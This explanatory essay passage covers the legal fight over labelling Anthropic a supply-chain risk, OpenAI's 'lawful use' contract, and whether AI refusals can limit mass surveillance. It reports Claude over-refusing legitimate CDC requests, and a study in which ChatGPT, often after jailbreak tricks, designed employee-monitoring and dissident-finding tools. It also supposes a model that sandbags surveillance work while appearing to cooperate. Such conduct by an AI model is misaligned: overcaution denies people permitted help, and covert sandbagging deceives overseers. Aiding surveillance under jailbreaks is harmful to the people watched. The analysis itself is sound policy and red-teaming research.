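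The technical part of the argument is weaker. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government largely stopped claiming otherwise in the California case. The majority in Washington replied that the department will need new versions, since it can't use AI "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each version through training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But every AI company shapes its models through training, and the department tests each new version of Claude before using it.

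This is a good argument for the department to buy from someone else, which even the California judge agreed it could do. It doesn't justify Hegseth's February order, which forbade contractors to use Claude for their civilian customers.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, far more than the disputed agreement was worth. If the ruling stands, other companies deciding whether to refuse will have to expect similar losses.

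### OpenAI's agreement and the meaning of "lawful"

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. The company said it had the same red lines as Anthropic but would protect them differently, by running its models only in the cloud, with safety software it controlled and its own staff involved. The contract also cited existing surveillance laws, and OpenAI said those standards would continue to apply even if the laws changed.

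Defenders of the deal could fairly say that software able to block a request is better than a prohibition nobody can check. *All Lawful Use* accepts that such safeguards might work, but says OpenAI had published too little about them for outsiders to tell. It also doubts that the contract would hold the department to today's laws, because the first clause allows "all lawful purposes" without tying them to the law as of a given date.

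If OpenAI's software blocks only illegal surveillance, the agreement enforces the law but adds no further limit. To add one, the software would have to block some lawful surveillance, which would mean the department had accepted the kind of supplier's veto it punished Anthropic for wanting.

The difference matters because "lawful" covers a great deal, including, in the agencies' view, buying personal data without a warrant. *All Lawful Use* describes how an AI could then go through a large database of messages and give every citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The AI could also identify messages about a dissident that never mention the person's name, which a keyword search would miss.

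"Lawful" surveillance also includes keeping Americans' messages that agencies pick up "incidentally" while spying on foreigners, as under Section 702. According to the essay, officials don't call this "mass domestic surveillance", and they use "collecting" to mean searching the data rather than gathering it. A director of national intelligence could therefore deny under oath that the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. An official who promises not to conduct mass surveillance may mean something much narrower than most listeners assume.

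In early March, after criticism of the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additional wording that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. He also said the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The new wording addressed the critics' main example, but the word "intentional" still leaves room for data that an agency says it obtained incidentally.

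### When the model itself refuses

A company can also train a model to refuse surveillance work, even if the contract allows it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave. It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general models, and some specialised models may not fully fit it. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists mass surveillance among the harms its models should never be used to facilitate.

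Refusals can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

In practice, models may refuse much less than these documents suggest. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, released in October 2026, Hussain (2026) put 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May. They ranged from planning camera networks to inferring a person's health or politics. Half were in plain language, and half used tricks known to get around a model's safeguards. Hussain entered each request in a new session without logging in, and read every answer to judge whether it gave substantial help.

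ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests, or 60 percent, and with 40 of the 55 that used tricks. When Hussain added a standard trick to the 22 plain requests that had failed, eight succeeded.

| Type of plain request | Answered |
|---|---|
| Systems that combine several kinds of surveillance | 4 of 4 |
| Cameras, sensors and other infrastructure | 6 of 7 |
| Disinformation and censorship | 4 of 11 |
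| Automated monitoring with little human review | 2 of 7 |

In some of its answers, ChatGPT designed a product to estimate how likely each employee was to make a formal complaint, and wrote a program to monitor a chat group and rank its ten most influential members. When asked about suppressing protests, it first declined to help identify dissidents, but then described how a system for doing this would find the organisers.

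Hussain stresses that the percentages apply to this set of requests, not to ChatGPT in general. Some were ordinary technical requests that a city's traffic engineer might make, so a model that refused them all would be a nuisance. OpenAI's website also didn't show which version of the model had answered, which makes the test hard to repeat.

The study also covers advice, while mass monitoring would need a model to do the watching itself. That may be harder to refuse because each piece of the job looks harmless, as with unmasking forum users. A model asked to describe one frame from a street camera can't determine whether the camera belongs to a shop or to a national system for tracking dissidents. Training a model to refuse works best when the user reveals the purpose, and a government that expects a refusal has a strong reason to hide it.

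### How long refusals can hold

A boycott fails if even one supplier agrees to do the work. Patel counts about half a dozen competitors the department could use instead of Anthropic. If six companies each had an 80 percent chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance that all six refused would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. If fear of punishment cut each company's chance of refusing to 50 percent, the chance that all six refused would be less than 2 percent.

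Google's experience also suggests that refusal may achieve little. In 2019, after employees protested, the company left Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. The project continued without Google, and Hussain cites reports that a later Maven system, built by Palantir, includes a language model.

Patel's main objection is that governments will soon not need a willing supplier. Patel argues that the best commercial models of early 2027 may be able to run mass surveillance, and that open-weight models should match them by late 2027 or 2028. A government could download one and remove any training that made it refuse. Open models are probably already good enough to describe camera footage, since Patel used the price of one to estimate the cost of reading every American camera.

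Refusals may delay surveillance longer for tasks that still need the most capable models, by about a year on Patel's dates. A government would also need enormous amounts of computing and engineers to connect its databases, and the companies that provide these could refuse as well. But the US government can put pressure on them because it decides on permits for the new power generation that data centres need, enforces competition law, and is a large customer of theirs.

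A year's delay helps only if someone uses it, for instance to pass a law against buying data in bulk. Patel puts more weight on the example a refusal sets. Once the technology is cheap, Patel argues, the main obstacle to mass surveillance will be the public's expectation that the government does not conduct it, and Anthropic's refusal helps establish that expectation.

The early evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI took the contract almost immediately, but felt obliged to claim the same red lines and then strengthen its wording. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and retired senior officers, but only one brief supporting the government. These groups don't represent the general public, but a surveillance programme would need lawyers, officers and AI engineers.

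### Should unelected companies decide?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a government that spies too much or too little. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help catch a bomber, or demand a favour in return for helping. Other companies might also set red lines that people who like Anthropic's would oppose.

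Patel replies that winning an election does not give a government the right to make everyone help it. A company that declines to sell also leaves the government free to act. Other suppliers existed, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to one. The reply would be much weaker if only one company's AI could do an essential task, because that company's refusal would then decide the matter for the whole country.

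It also matters whether the buyer knows about the refusal in advance. Henderson described Anthropic's conduct as "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions, which the department could read before it signed. A model trained to deliberately do surveillance work badly while appearing to cooperate would deserve to be labeled a supply-chain risk. It would also be deceiving the people responsible for it, who would have good reason to shut it down.

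Patel would like companies to publish different constitutions and let users choose among them, because a government that dictated an AI's values could prohibit all refusals. This competition protects customers who want a model that refuses unethical requests, but it does little for the people under surveillance, because the government is the customer and can choose the model that refuses least.
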